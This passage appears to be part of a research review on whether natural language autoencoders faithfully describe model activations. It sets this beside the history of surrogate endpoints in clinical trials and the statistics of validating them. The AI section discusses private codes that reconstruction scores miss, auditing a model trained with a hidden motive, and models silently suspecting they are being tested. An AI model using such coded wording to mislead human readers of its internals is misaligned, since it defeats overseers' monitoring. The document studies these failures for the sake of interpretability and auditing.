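Usefulness barely changed on these questions, but a separate score for predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification fell by two points for Qwen and four for Apertus. Truthfulness improved, but most claims are still unsupported, which is unsurprising because the new reward still doesn't compare any claim with the passage. Lek and colleagues caution that differences in how they ran the models make it hard to credit the improvement to the new reward alone.

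### Wording that is "grounded but false"

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tests which claims in a description the reconstruction depends on by changing one claim to a false alternative and checking whether the reconstruction gets worse. If it does, the claim is called grounded. On Anthropic's released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, reconstruction scored 0.84 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded. Paraphrasing the description did little damage, while masking its content words ruined the reconstruction, so the score seems to depend on the description's gist. The 2% is a lower bound because the test misses many claims that matter. In a control with a topic that the activation was known to contain, the test detected that topic only 28% of the time.

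Dingeto also built small artificial worlds in which every fact was known, and found in them the private codes that Jethani and colleagues had warned about. In all five runs with standard training, the pair developed wording that was "grounded but false": the statement was wrong, but the reconstructor relied on it. In one run, the code used a fact that the model had not yet read, so the sentence could not have been describing that fact. When Dingeto swapped in a reconstructor that had never seen the pair's outputs, the share of coded claims that counted as grounded fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, with no similar drop for true claims. The swap works on the same principle as EVAL-X.

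Rewarding the verbaliser directly for grounded claims raised its score on that reward, but an independent check showed no improvement. The gain came from merging and rearranging sentences. Dingeto had more success changing the model under study. The method, RECAP, trains that model to keep chosen facts in a form that a simple program, called a probe, can read from its activations. In the artificial worlds, the codes disappeared and new verbalisers stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time. On a small real model, Pythia-160M, 44–46% of the words that verbalisers named were correct, compared with 6% without RECAP. The probe was better than the verbaliser at judging which statements were true, but only for facts chosen in advance.

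It is less clear that codes are a big problem in the released autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the reconstruction got only slightly worse. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, swapped in reconstructors from another family of autoencoders and found signs of private conventions in the autoencoder for Gemma-3-12B but not in the one for Qwen2.5-7B.

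Denamganaï also proved that no reconstruction score can rule out such conventions. Suppose the verbaliser always swaps "guilty" and "innocent", and the reconstructor swaps them back before reconstructing. Every reconstruction score stays the same, but a human reader gets every verdict wrong. What a person can learn from a description depends on whether the pair uses words as the person does, which the score does not measure.

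### Identifying a state without explaining it

Even without a code, a description may be good enough to recognise an activation and still be wrong about it. Denamganaï tested this with 96 conversations for Qwen and 93 for Gemma. For each conversation, a model wrote a short true account and several versions with one or two claims altered, and a judge model ranked them. On the scoring scale, 0% is chance, measured by giving the judge shuffled evidence, and 100% is a perfect ranking. Judges with access to the conversation scored 92–100%, while those that read only the autoencoder's description scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. Programs working from Qwen's descriptions or activations scored 58–74% when they only had to match an account to its conversation.

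Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this follows from the reward. They imagine a description saying that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words to find the right activation. If so, removing the claim about softening bad news, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, could have little effect on the score. Any effect would depend on how far the change moved the reconstructed activation, not on whether the claim was true.

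They read the claim-deletion experiment in the same way. False claims close to the topic were more valuable for reconstruction than distant ones, which would not happen if reconstruction measured truth. All the deleted claims also concerned the passage, so the experiment provides no evidence about claims of the "deciding to soften" kind.

The best argument for the method is that it has helped auditors find things they could then confirm by other means. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the switch. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to search for training examples with translated questions and untranslated answers, which they found. In another test, an auditing program had to discover a hidden motive that a model's developers had trained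 into it. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them, even with other tools for inspecting the model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also showed that changing a description can change what the model does. In one experiment, a user asked Claude for an odd number while the system prompt implied a reward for even ones, and Claude usually gave an even number. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to Claude's activations. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that the wording is connected to the model's choice, but say that the state might be a belief, a stored instruction or a leaning towards a certain output, and that each would respond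 to this edit in the same way.

The defenders advise auditors to read for recurring themes and check each hypothesis with another method, rather than trust individual sentences. They found that claims about themes were more often right than claims about details, and that claims recurring in the descriptions of neighbouring words were more likely to be true. When descriptions are used this way, an invented book title wastes some of an auditor's time but does little harm. It would be a serious corruption if someone quoted the description as evidence.

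Their advice works less well where no other method exists. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the descriptions to estimate how often Claude suspects that it is being tested without saying so. The estimates were higher for tests than for ordinary use, and tended to fall when the researchers made the tests more realistic. This supports their reading. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that only registers artificial-looking prompts would behave the same way, and nobody can observe the belief directly.

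Denamganaï did find one question about a model's reasoning with a known answer. The question is whether a hint in the prompt caused the model's choice in a multiple-choice test, which can be checked by running the model again without the hint. A simple probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations of both Qwen and Gemma, but the autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them could learn little about its influence. Both models are small, and the result may not hold for an autoencoder trained on a model as large as Claude.

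## Surrogate endpoints and their failures in medicine

Judging a rewrite by its label is quicker than checking every claim. Medical researchers have used similar shortcuts for decades. For example, a trial of a heart drug may measure patients' cholesterol because finding out whether the drug keeps people alive would take years. Cholesterol is then a surrogate endpoint, a measure used in place of the outcome that matters because it is quicker or cheaper to observe. The outcome that matters, here survival, is the true endpoint.

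*Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) uses a definition by Robert Temple of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in which a surrogate is a laboratory measurement or physical sign that replaces a direct measure of "how a patient feels, functions or survives". Researchers expect a treatment's effect on the surrogate to reflect its effect on the patient, but a measure can meet this definition even if they are wrong. *A Surrogate Endpoint Based Provisional Approval Causal Roadmap* (Gilbert, Peng and colleagues, 2024) adopts a stricter definition from 2016, which requires the surrogate to reliably predict the treatment's effect on the patient. Many measures that doctors call surrogates have never been shown to do this.

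Surrogates are attractive because deaths and fractures are slow to occur and uncommon in most trials. Suppose 3% of patients die within a year and a drug would prevent a quarter of those deaths. A trial needs about 14,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction. If the drug also shifts a blood value by half a standard deviation, a trial that measures only the blood value needs about 130 patients and may finish in weeks.

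Fleming and DeMets describe a trial of finasteride for preventing prostate cancer that might have needed more than 50,000 men to show an effect on symptoms or deaths. Using cancers found by biopsy as the endpoint cut that number to about a third. But about 30% of men over 50 have a prostate cancer that causes no symptoms, and fewer than 3% develop a fatal one. The drug could therefore reduce positive biopsies without preventing any deaths.

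A trial of the true endpoint may be nearly impossible for a rare disease. Group B streptococcus, a bacterium that can kill newborns, causes invasive disease in about 1 to 3 of every 1,000 live births. When Gilbert and colleagues wrote, no one had run a large trial of whether a vaccine prevents it. Developers were instead seeking provisional approval based on antibody levels in umbilical cord blood.

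### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have premature beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. According to Fleming and DeMets, this ventricular arrhythmia makes death from heart complications, particularly sudden death, almost four times as likely. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's registry entry, puts the number of sudden deaths in the United States at more than 400,000 a year. The drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine were good at suppressing the premature beats, so doctors had reason to hope that they would also prevent sudden deaths.

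The FDA approved the drugs for patients whose arrhythmias were life-threatening or caused severe symptoms. No one had tested whether they reduced deaths, but more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them. Much of this use was off-label, in patients outside the approved group.

CAST tested the drugs in heart attack survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour but few or no symptoms.

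1. Doctors gave patients the drugs and used a portable heart monitor to see whether the premature beats went away.
2. Patients whose arrhythmia a drug suppressed went on to the main trial. By 30 March 1989, this had happened with 1,727 of 2,309 patients (75%).
3. The investigators randomly assigned these patients to an active drug or a placebo, without telling them or their doctors which.
4. They then counted the deaths in each group.

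Because of the selection in step 2, everyone in the main trial, including the placebo group, had an arrhythmia that the drugs could suppress. If suppressing premature beats prevents sudden death, those given the drugs should have benefited. A failure could not be explained by patients whose arrhythmia the drugs had never suppressed. The selection may also have made the drugs look safer than they were, because a patient who reacted badly in the first stage would not have entered the main trial.

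The trial's safety board reviewed the data on 11 April 1989 and, according to the editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, was surprised by the results. After an average of 10 months, 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) puts the relative risk at 2.5, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.5. Trials that stop early tend to exaggerate effects, but even the lower bound means 60% more deaths. The investigators stopped giving patients the two drugs.

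NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives final totals of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

This is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming (2020), in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, write that the drugs tripled the death rate, but in the final figures the rate was 2.4 times as high.

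A doctor prescribing the drugs would probably not have noticed the harm. Fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks were about equally common in both groups. The doctor would have seen fewer premature beats and, occasionally, the death of a patient who was already at high risk.

Moricizine stayed in the study for a second trial, which also ended early. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a review of both trials, reports too many cardiac deaths in the first two weeks of treatment and little chance of showing a long-term benefit.

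### How a surrogate can mislead

The premature beats predicted death but still failed as a surrogate. Fleming and DeMets describe four ways a treatment's effect on a surrogate can differ from its effect on the patient.

1. The surrogate is not on the causal path from the disease to the outcome. Grey hair predicts death, for instance, but dyeing it does not prolong life.
2. The disease causes the outcome by several paths, and the treatment affects only the one that runs through the surrogate.
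3. The treatment works by a path that bypasses the surrogate, or the surrogate is too insensitive to register the effect.
4. The treatment also affects the outcome in ways that have nothing to do with the disease process.

They think unintended effects of the treatment are usually the most plausible explanation. But they call their explanations of individual cases speculative, because researchers seldom fully understand either the disease or the drug, even in retrospect.

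In CAST, the premature beats may have been only a sign of a damaged heart. That would explain why suppressing them did no good, but not why more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on placebo. The drugs must have done harm themselves. They may have provoked fatal arrhythmias while suppressing harmless ones. Patients on the drugs also had more deaths from other heart problems, many from shock after a new heart attack, which suggests that the drugs may also have left the heart less able to survive such an attack. The investigators concluded that the mechanism was unknown.

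Other heart drugs have done similar damage. Quinidine helps keep the heart in a normal rhythm after treatment for atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat. In six trials that Fleming and DeMets cite, 50% of patients on quinidine still had a normal rhythm after a year, compared with 25% of the others, but 2.9% of the quinidine patients died, compared with 0.8% of the others. Milrinone makes a failing heart contract more strongly, so it pumps more blood and patients can exercise more. But in a trial, 29% of patients on milrinone died, compared with 23% on placebo.

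Milrinone is a less clear-cut case, because being able to exercise is valuable in itself. Some patients might reasonably accept a higher risk of death in return for feeling better. Fleming and DeMets reply that patients and doctors can't make that choice without knowing the effect on mortality.

A treatment can also change a surrogate too little, or too briefly, to help patients. In trials covering almost 1,400 patients with advanced colorectal cancer, adding leucovorin to fluorouracil raised the share whose tumours shrank substantially from 11% to 23%, but survival was almost the same (relative risk 0.97). Fleming and DeMets point out that few of the tumours disappeared completely, that the shrinkage may not have lasted, and that the treatment is toxic.

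Surrogates can also make an effective treatment look useless. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get serious infections because some of their immune cells engulf bacteria but cannot kill them. Researchers expected the drug interferon gamma to restore the killing, and at first planned a placebo-controlled trial just long enough to measure that effect in the laboratory. They lengthened the trial before it began. The drug cut serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on the laboratory measures, so the shorter trial would have missed its benefit.

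### Torcetrapib

Heart attacks tend to be less common in people with high HDL cholesterol and more common in people with high LDL cholesterol. Torcetrapib, a Pfizer drug, blocks CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between HDL and LDL particles. In the ILLUMINATE trial, 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease took atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, either alone or with torcetrapib. After 12 months, HDL had risen by 72% and LDL had fallen by 25% in the torcetrapib group.

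A safety board reviewed the major events every month. On 1 December 2006, it counted 82 deaths with torcetrapib and 51 without, according to the Pink Sheet (2006), a drug industry newsletter. Pfizer abandoned the drug the next day. The investigators had planned to follow patients for an average of 4.5 years, but the median follow-up was 550 days, according to NEJM Journal Watch. In the final analysis, the death rate was 58% higher with torcetrapib (95% confidence interval 14% to 119%), and the rate of major cardiovascular events was 25% higher (9% to 44%).

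The drug had at least one harmful effect unrelated to cholesterol, raising systolic blood pressure by an average of 5.4 mm Hg. It also raised levels of aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt and lose potassium. Blood pressure alone does not seem to explain the deaths. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose pressure rose more were less likely to die than those whose pressure rose less, and that deaths from causes unrelated to the heart also increased. But the risk of death was higher among patients whose potassium fell more than the median, which suggests that aldosterone may have played a role. These comparisons were not randomized, so patients who reacted differently to the drug may also have differed in other ways.

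Torcetrapib therefore probably belongs with the drugs that do harm through another mechanism. But the investigators could not rule out that blocking CETP is itself harmful, and the trial can't show whether raising HDL does any good, because the harm could have hidden any benefit.

### Sodium fluoride

Osteoporosis thins the bones and makes them more likely to break. Sodium fluoride stimulates bone growth, and many doctors prescribed it for osteoporosis although the FDA had not approved it for that use. In a four-year trial, 202 postmenopausal women with osteoporosis and previously broken vertebrae took calcium and either 75 mg of fluoride a day or a placebo.

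In the fluoride group, bone density rose by 35% in the lower spine and by 10–12% at two sites in the hip. But the women on fluoride had 163 new vertebral fractures, compared with 136 in the placebo group, and 72 other fractures, compared with 24. The difference in vertebral fractures could easily be due to chance, though Fleming and DeMets describe them simply as more frequent with fluoride. The difference in other fractures is much less likely to be due to chance. Only 135 of the women completed the trial, which is a weakness, but later evidence supports the main result. Haguenauer's review of several trials, *Fluoride can increase bone mineral density lumbar spine*, found no reduction in vertebral fractures, and more fractures elsewhere at higher doses.

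Bone density, unlike grey hair, lies on the causal path, because losing mineral weakens bone. But fluoride produced bone that was dense and brittle, so higher density no longer meant greater strength. It also added bone in the wrong places. The spongy bone of the spine became denser, while density fell by 4% in the shaft of the radius, a forearm bone made mostly of hard outer bone. The treatment improved the surrogate but not the disease, much as training on a task score can raise the score without improving fidelity.

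### Voxelotor and accelerated approval

Under accelerated approval, US law allows the FDA to approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run further trials to confirm that patients benefit. Some of these drugs will turn out not to work, but others will reach patients sooner. Earlier access is a serious argument for the rule when patients have no good alternative, and Gilbert and colleagues count more than 10,000 rare diseases without an approved treatment.

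Voxelotor, a drug for sickle cell disease that Pfizer sold as Oxbryta, shows how surrogate endpoints can fail. Sickle cell disease is an inherited disorder in which haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, clumps into long chains after releasing its oxygen. The cells become stiff and curved, break down early and block small blood vessels, causing anaemia, attacks of severe pain and sometimes strokes. Voxelotor prevents the clumping. Vichinsky, Hoppe and colleagues reasoned in *A Phase 3 Randomized Trial of Voxelotor in Sickle Cell Disease* (2019) that because clumping drives the disease, preventing it could improve patients' outcomes.

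The surrogate was the amount of haemoglobin in the blood. In the main trial of 274 patients, it rose over 72 weeks by an average of 1.0 g/dL at the higher dose, 0.5 g/dL at the lower dose and not at all on placebo, according to the NHS's *Voxelotor in adolescents and adults with sickle cell disease (HOPE)*. The FDA granted voxelotor accelerated approval in 2019 for patients aged 12 and over, and in 2021 for children aged 4 to 11 (FDA, *Oxbryta (voxelotor) by Pfizer*). The European Union authorised it in 2022.

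Pfizer withdrew voxelotor worldwide in September 2024. In a trial of children at higher risk of stroke, 8 had died on voxelotor and 2 on placebo. Medical Brief puts the size of that trial at 236 people. In a trial for leg ulcers, one patient on voxelotor and none on placebo died in the first 12 weeks. Eight more died in the next 12 weeks, when everyone was taking the drug. Patients on voxelotor also had more attacks of severe pain than those on placebo.

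The numbers are small. If the two groups of children were the same size and the drug had no effect on deaths, ten deaths would split at least as unevenly as 8 to 2 by chance about 11% of the time. The later deaths in the ulcer trial have no comparison group, and the final analysis of two patient registries did not confirm an earlier sign that pain attacks had become more frequent. But the manufacturer has to show that a drug's benefits exceed its risks, and the main trial had found no reduction in pain attacks. In October 2025, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) recommended keeping the authorisation suspended. Pfizer (2026) told patients in a letter of 4 August 2026 that, after discussions with the FDA, it saw no viable way to bring the drug back to the US market.

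The EMA found no clear explanation for the deaths. Higher haemoglobin may have stopped being a reliable sign of benefit, as higher bone density did with fluoride. Voxelotor makes haemoglobin bind oxygen more tightly, so a patient's haemoglobin can rise without more oxygen reaching the brain and other organs. This mechanism is plausible, but the trials do not show that it caused any of the deaths.

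The trial in children also used a surrogate endpoint. According to its title in Pfizer (2025), a summary of the results, it tested the drug's effect on an ultrasound measurement of blood flow in the brain, which doctors use to predict strokes. The trial was not designed to measure strokes or deaths, but the deaths became known because trials record serious harms whatever their main endpoint is.

Obeticholic acid, sold as Ocaliva, received accelerated approval in 2016 for primary biliary cholangitis, a disease that destroys the small bile ducts of the liver. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Intercept Pharmaceuticals Withdraws Ocaliva Shelves Following Regulator Request* explains that approval was based on a fall in alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme in the blood, and that no one had established a benefit for survival or symptoms. The required follow-up trial did not confirm a benefit. According to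 PRIA's *FDA Approves Withdrawal of Obeticholic Acid Drug Applications from Market* (2025), early-stage patients who took the drug in that trial had more liver transplants and deaths. The approval ended on 24 November 2025, more than nine years after it began.

### Surrogates that have held up

Blood pressure is one of the best-supported surrogates. High pressure damages arteries, so it lies on the causal path to strokes and heart attacks, and trials have repeatedly shown that lowering it helps patients. In a large early trial, total mortality was 17% lower among patients with mildly high blood pressure who followed a treatment programme that began with diuretics, drugs that make the body excrete salt and water. A later trial of low-dose diuretics in older people found fewer strokes and heart attacks.

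In 1996, Fleming and DeMets accepted blood pressure as a reliable surrogate for low-dose diuretics but not for newer drugs. At the time, two newer classes, ACE inhibitors and calcium channel blockers, made up nearly half of treatment and cost up to 30 times as much as diuretics. No completed randomised trial had tested whether either class prevented heart attacks or deaths in people with high blood pressure but no established heart disease, and one observational study suggested that calcium channel blockers might cause heart attacks. Large trials have since tested both classes, and by 2020 DeMets and colleagues cited blood pressure as a validated surrogate for trials of antihypertensive drugs. They still warn that a surrogate proven for one class of drugs may fail for another class, or even for another drug in the same class.

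Cholesterol trials show the reason for this caution. Fleming and DeMets describe an analysis of 50 trials of diets, hormones and drugs that lowered cholesterol by an average of 10%. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total mortality rose by 1%. (These figures are consistent if coronary disease caused about 70% of deaths in the comparison groups.) In a later Scandinavian trial, simvastatin, a statin, lowered cholesterol by 25% and total mortality by 30% in patients with heart disease. A doctor who saw only the cholesterol figures for simvastatin and torcetrapib could have expected both to save lives.

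HIV trials used CD4 counts as a surrogate for progression to AIDS or death. The virus destroys CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, and people with few of them are more likely to develop AIDS. Fleming and DeMets report that treatment significantly improved CD4 counts in 13 of 16 major trials, but delayed AIDS or death in only 7 of those 13. They compare this accuracy to a coin toss. In the Concorde trial, 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms started the drug zidovudine either immediately or when symptoms appeared. Immediate treatment kept CD4 counts higher, but 175 people in that group progressed to AIDS, a related condition or death, compared with 171 in the deferred group. In total, 95 people died in the immediate group and 76 in the deferred group.

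Viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, has been a much better surrogate, although Fleming and DeMets had doubts about it in 1996. The first protease inhibitors reduced it substantially, but only briefly. Later drug combinations kept the virus suppressed for years, and deaths from AIDS fell steeply where patients could get these drugs. Regulators now routinely approve HIV drugs based on viral suppression. Viral load has an advantage over the CD4 count because the virus causes the disease, while the CD4 count reflects only part of the damage. A small or temporary fall in viral load would still be much weaker evidence that patients will live longer.

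The surrogate in CAST had a plausible causal story, so a surrogate needs stronger evidence than that. The best evidence comes from many completed trials that measured both the surrogate and the true endpoint, which statisticians can use to test whether effects on one predict effects on the other. The answer can depend on the surrogate and the clinical setting, as it does with fluorouracil. In advanced colorectal cancer, tumour shrinkage was a poor guide to whether a treatment would prolong life. But for fluorouracil-based treatment after colon cancer surgery, DeMets and colleagues consider "death or cancer recurrence" a validated surrogate.

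Fleming and DeMets wrote in 1996 that researchers had rarely validated surrogates rigorously. They recommended using surrogates mainly in early trials, to decide which treatments deserve a large trial with true endpoints. Surrogates can be unreliable even in early trials. Checkpoint inhibitors are cancer drugs that help the immune system attack tumours, and patients whose tumours shrink on these drugs live longer than patients whose tumours do not. Yet across 24 randomised early-stage trials that DeMets and colleagues discuss, the correlation between a drug's effect on tumour shrinkage and its effect on survival was only 0.57, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.23 to 0.89. The correlation was 0.42 for another common surrogate, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. Checkpoint inhibitors can have effects that appear long after the first scans, so a surrogate that worked for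 chemotherapy may not work for these drugs.

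## How medicine decides whether a surrogate can be trusted

As the checkpoint inhibitor trials show, a surrogate can help predict how long a patient will live but be only a rough guide to how much a drug prolongs life. The biostatistician Ross Prentice published the first formal criteria for surrogates in 1989. His criteria concern patients within a single trial, while later methods compare the results of many trials.

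### Prentice's criteria

Let Z be the treatment (1 for the drug, 0 for the control), S the surrogate and Y the true endpoint. Prentice defines S as a surrogate for Y if a test of the hypothesis that the treatment has no effect on S is also a valid test of that hypothesis for Y. In symbols, P(S | Z) = P(S) exactly when P(Y | Z) = P(Y). The definition applies to a particular treatment and true endpoint.

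Researchers usually check four operational criteria.

1. P(S | Z) ≠ P(S). The treatment affects the surrogate.
2. P(Y | Z) ≠ P(Y). The treatment affects the true endpoint.
3. P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y). The surrogate helps to predict the true endpoint.
4. P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S). For patients with the same surrogate value, knowing who got the drug does not improve the prediction.

The fourth criterion is the hardest to meet. It rules out any direct effect of the treatment on the true endpoint, and any effect through an unmeasured variable (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026, *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*).

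If the surrogate has only two values, such as a good or a poor blood test, and the fourth criterion holds, then

effect on Y = (effect on S) × (difference in Y between patients with good and poor values).

The third criterion means that the last factor is not zero. The drug therefore affects Y if and only if it affects S, as the definition requires. With more than two values, this equivalence can fail because gains at one end of the scale can cancel losses at the other.

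A strong correlation doesn't guarantee that the fourth criterion holds. The table shows an invented trial with 1,000 patients in each group.

| Group | Blood value | Patients | Survivors | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Good | 400 | 360 | 90% |
| Control | Poor | 600 | 240 | 40% |
| Drug | Good | 800 | 640 | 80% |
| Drug | Poor | 200 | 60 | 30% |

In both groups, survival is 50 percentage points higher among patients with a good value. The drug doubles the number of patients with a good value and raises overall survival from 60% to 70%, so the first three criteria hold. The fourth fails, because patients with the same blood value do 10 points worse on the drug. Someone who knew only the control group's survival rates and the drug's effect on the blood value would expect a gain of 20 points, which is twice the real gain. (The share of patients with a good value rises by 40 percentage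 points, and 40% of the 50-point difference in survival is 20 points.)

The 10-point gap might be a side effect of the drug, or it might arise because the extra 400 patients who reached a good value were frailer from the start. Randomisation makes the two whole groups comparable, but it does not do this for the patients with good values in each group, since the drug helped determine who they are.

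The fourth criterion is also awkward to test, because it requires a difference to be zero. A small trial may miss a difference because it has too few patients, and a very large one will probably find some difference even for an excellent surrogate. Researchers therefore wanted to measure how close a surrogate comes to meeting the criterion.

### The proportion of the effect explained

In 1992, Freedman and colleagues proposed measuring how much of the treatment effect disappears when the analysis takes the surrogate into account. If β is the treatment's overall effect on the true endpoint, and β_S is its effect among patients with the same surrogate value, the proportion explained is

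PE = 1 − β_S / β.

If the fourth criterion holds, β_S is zero and PE is 100%. If the surrogate accounts for none of the effect, β_S equals β and PE is zero.

In the invented trial, β is 10 points and β_S is −10, so the surrogate "explains" 200% of the effect. PE is not really a proportion, because a treatment can help through the surrogate while doing harm in another way. If the harm were 20 points instead of 10, the treatment would not change overall survival, and calculating PE would mean dividing by zero.

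PE is also very imprecise in more ordinary cases. Suppose a drug raises survival from 60% to 65%, and four of those five points come through the surrogate, so the true PE is 80%. With 1,000 patients in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the overall effect runs from about 0.8 to 9.2 points. Even if the researchers knew the four points exactly, PE could be anywhere from 43% to more than 500%. A trial needs an overwhelming treatment effect to estimate PE well, and few trials have one.

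In *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics in the Validation*, Ge, Shohoudi and colleagues (2026) call the measure highly unstable and say its strict assumptions do not always hold. For example, the formula assumes that β_S is the same at every value of the surrogate.

### Comparing many trials

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues proposed in 2000 to analyse several trials together, with each trial providing one observation of how a treatment's effect on the surrogate relates to its effect on the true endpoint. For endpoints measured on a continuous scale, a simple version of the model for patients in trial i is

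S = μ_i + α_i Z + e_S and Y = ν_i + β_i Z + e_Y.

Here μ_i and ν_i are the control group's averages for the surrogate and the true endpoint, α_i and β_i are the treatment's effects on them, and e_S and e_Y are each patient's residuals.

The individual-level association is the squared correlation between e_S and e_Y. It measures how well a patient's surrogate predicts that patient's outcome once the treatment is known, which is what a doctor needs to give a prognosis. The trial-level association, or trial-level R², is the squared correlation between α_i and β_i across trials. It measures how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the true endpoint, and a regulator needs this measure when deciding whether to approve a drug.

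The next table shows five invented trials under two scenarios. The effects on the surrogate are the same in both, and all figures are in percentage points.

| Trial | Rise in patients with a good blood value | Gain in survival, scenario 1 | Gain in survival, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| B | 20 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 30 | 6 | 9 |
| D | 40 | 11 | 3 |
| E | 50 | 12 | 8 |

In scenario 1, trials with larger effects on the blood value also have larger effects on survival, and the trial-level R² is 0.96. In scenario 2, the trial-level R² is 0.002, so a drug's effect on the blood value is almost useless for predicting how many lives it will save. Within every trial in both scenarios, the survival rate might still be 50 percentage points higher among patients with a good blood value, which would make the individual-level association equally strong in both.

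The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a real benefit, meaning that the 95% prediction interval for the effect on the true endpoint lies entirely above zero. A high R² does not indicate how large this threshold is.

1. Fit a line through the trials. In scenario 1, it is: gain in survival = 0.28 × rise in good values − 1.4.
2. Calculate the prediction interval for a new trial at each possible rise. It allows for the scatter of the trials around the line and for uncertainty about the line itself.
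3. Find the smallest rise at which the whole interval is above zero.

For a rise of 10 points, the predicted gain in survival is 1.4 points, but the interval runs from −3.0 to 5.8, so the drug might do harm. The surrogate threshold effect, the smallest rise for which the whole interval is above zero, is about 19 points. In scenario 2, no rise within the range of the trials is large enough.

The drug in the two-group table increases good values by 40 points and survival by 10, close to the 9.8 that the line from scenario 1 predicts. The surrogate fails Prentice's fourth criterion for this drug, but a surrogate can miss part of a drug's effect and still be useful, as long as it misses a similar part each time.

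These calculations treat each trial's results as exact. But if the drug group happens to contain healthier patients, both its blood values and its survival will look better, so chance alone can create a correlation between the two effects. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (Stijven and Gilbert, 2026) therefore estimates how much of the variation is due to chance and subtracts it. The paper calls comparing trials the gold standard for evaluating surrogates. The main practical weakness of this approach is that it needs many trials that measured both endpoints.

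### The surrogate paradox

A second, hypothetical drug improves blood values as much as the drug in the two-group table but has a worse side effect. Of 1,000 patients who take it, 800 have good values and 60% of them (480) survive, while 200 have poor values and 10% of them (20) survive. Overall survival is 50%, compared with 60% in the control group. The drug improves the surrogate, and patients with better surrogate values survive more often, but the drug causes more deaths than it prevents. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, and the arrhythmia drugs in CAST are its best-known example.

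The paradox can also occur without side effects. Suppose everyone in the control group has a blood value of 100, while a drug raises the value to 140 in half the treated patients and lowers it to 80 in the other half. The average is then 110 in the treated group. Suppose also that, in both groups, 50% of patients survive at a value of 80, 80% at 100 and 85% at 140. Survival is then 67.5% with the drug, compared with 80% without it. The fourth criterion holds, but the paradox still occurs because the drug reduces the chance of survival in one half of the patients more than it increases it in the other.

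*A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) cites a 2002 proof by Wang and Taylor that three conditions together rule out the paradox. When higher values of S and Y are better, the conditions are as follows.

1. Among treated patients, the average outcome never gets worse as the surrogate rises.
2. Whatever cut-off one chooses, the share of patients above it is at least as large in the treatment group as in the control group.
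3. At every value of the surrogate, treated patients do at least as well on average as control patients.

To see why they suffice, let μ₁(s) and μ₀(s) be the average outcomes of treated and control patients whose surrogate value is s, and let F₁ and F₀ be the distributions of the surrogate in the two groups. The treatment's effect on the true endpoint is then

Δ = ∫ μ₁ dF₁ − ∫ μ₀ dF₀ = (∫ μ₁ dF₁ − ∫ μ₁ dF₀) + ∫ (μ₁ − μ₀) dF₀.

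The part in the first brackets is the effect of moving patients to different surrogate values, and it can't be negative if the first two conditions hold. The last part compares patients with the same surrogate value, and it can't be negative if the third condition holds.

The drug that lowers half the patients' readings to 80 violates the second condition, and the drug with the worse side effect violates the third. The original drug in the two-group table also violates the third, yet it saves lives. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a researcher who finds that one fails still does not know whether the surrogate is safe to use.

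Margueritte and colleagues describe a related idea, the "consistent" surrogate, which Chen and colleagues defined in 2007. A surrogate is consistent if the sign of the treatment's effect on the surrogate, multiplied by the sign of the surrogate's causal effect on the outcome, equals the sign of the treatment's effect on the outcome. This rules out the paradox, but checking it requires knowing the surrogate's causal effect on the outcome, which a correlation between them doesn't provide.

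Hsiao and Parast also point out that nobody can check the first or third condition in a new trial that measures only the surrogate. That is where the conditions would be useful, because a completed trial that measured the true endpoint already shows whether the treatment did harm. Hsiao and Parast therefore estimate the probability of harm in the new trial.

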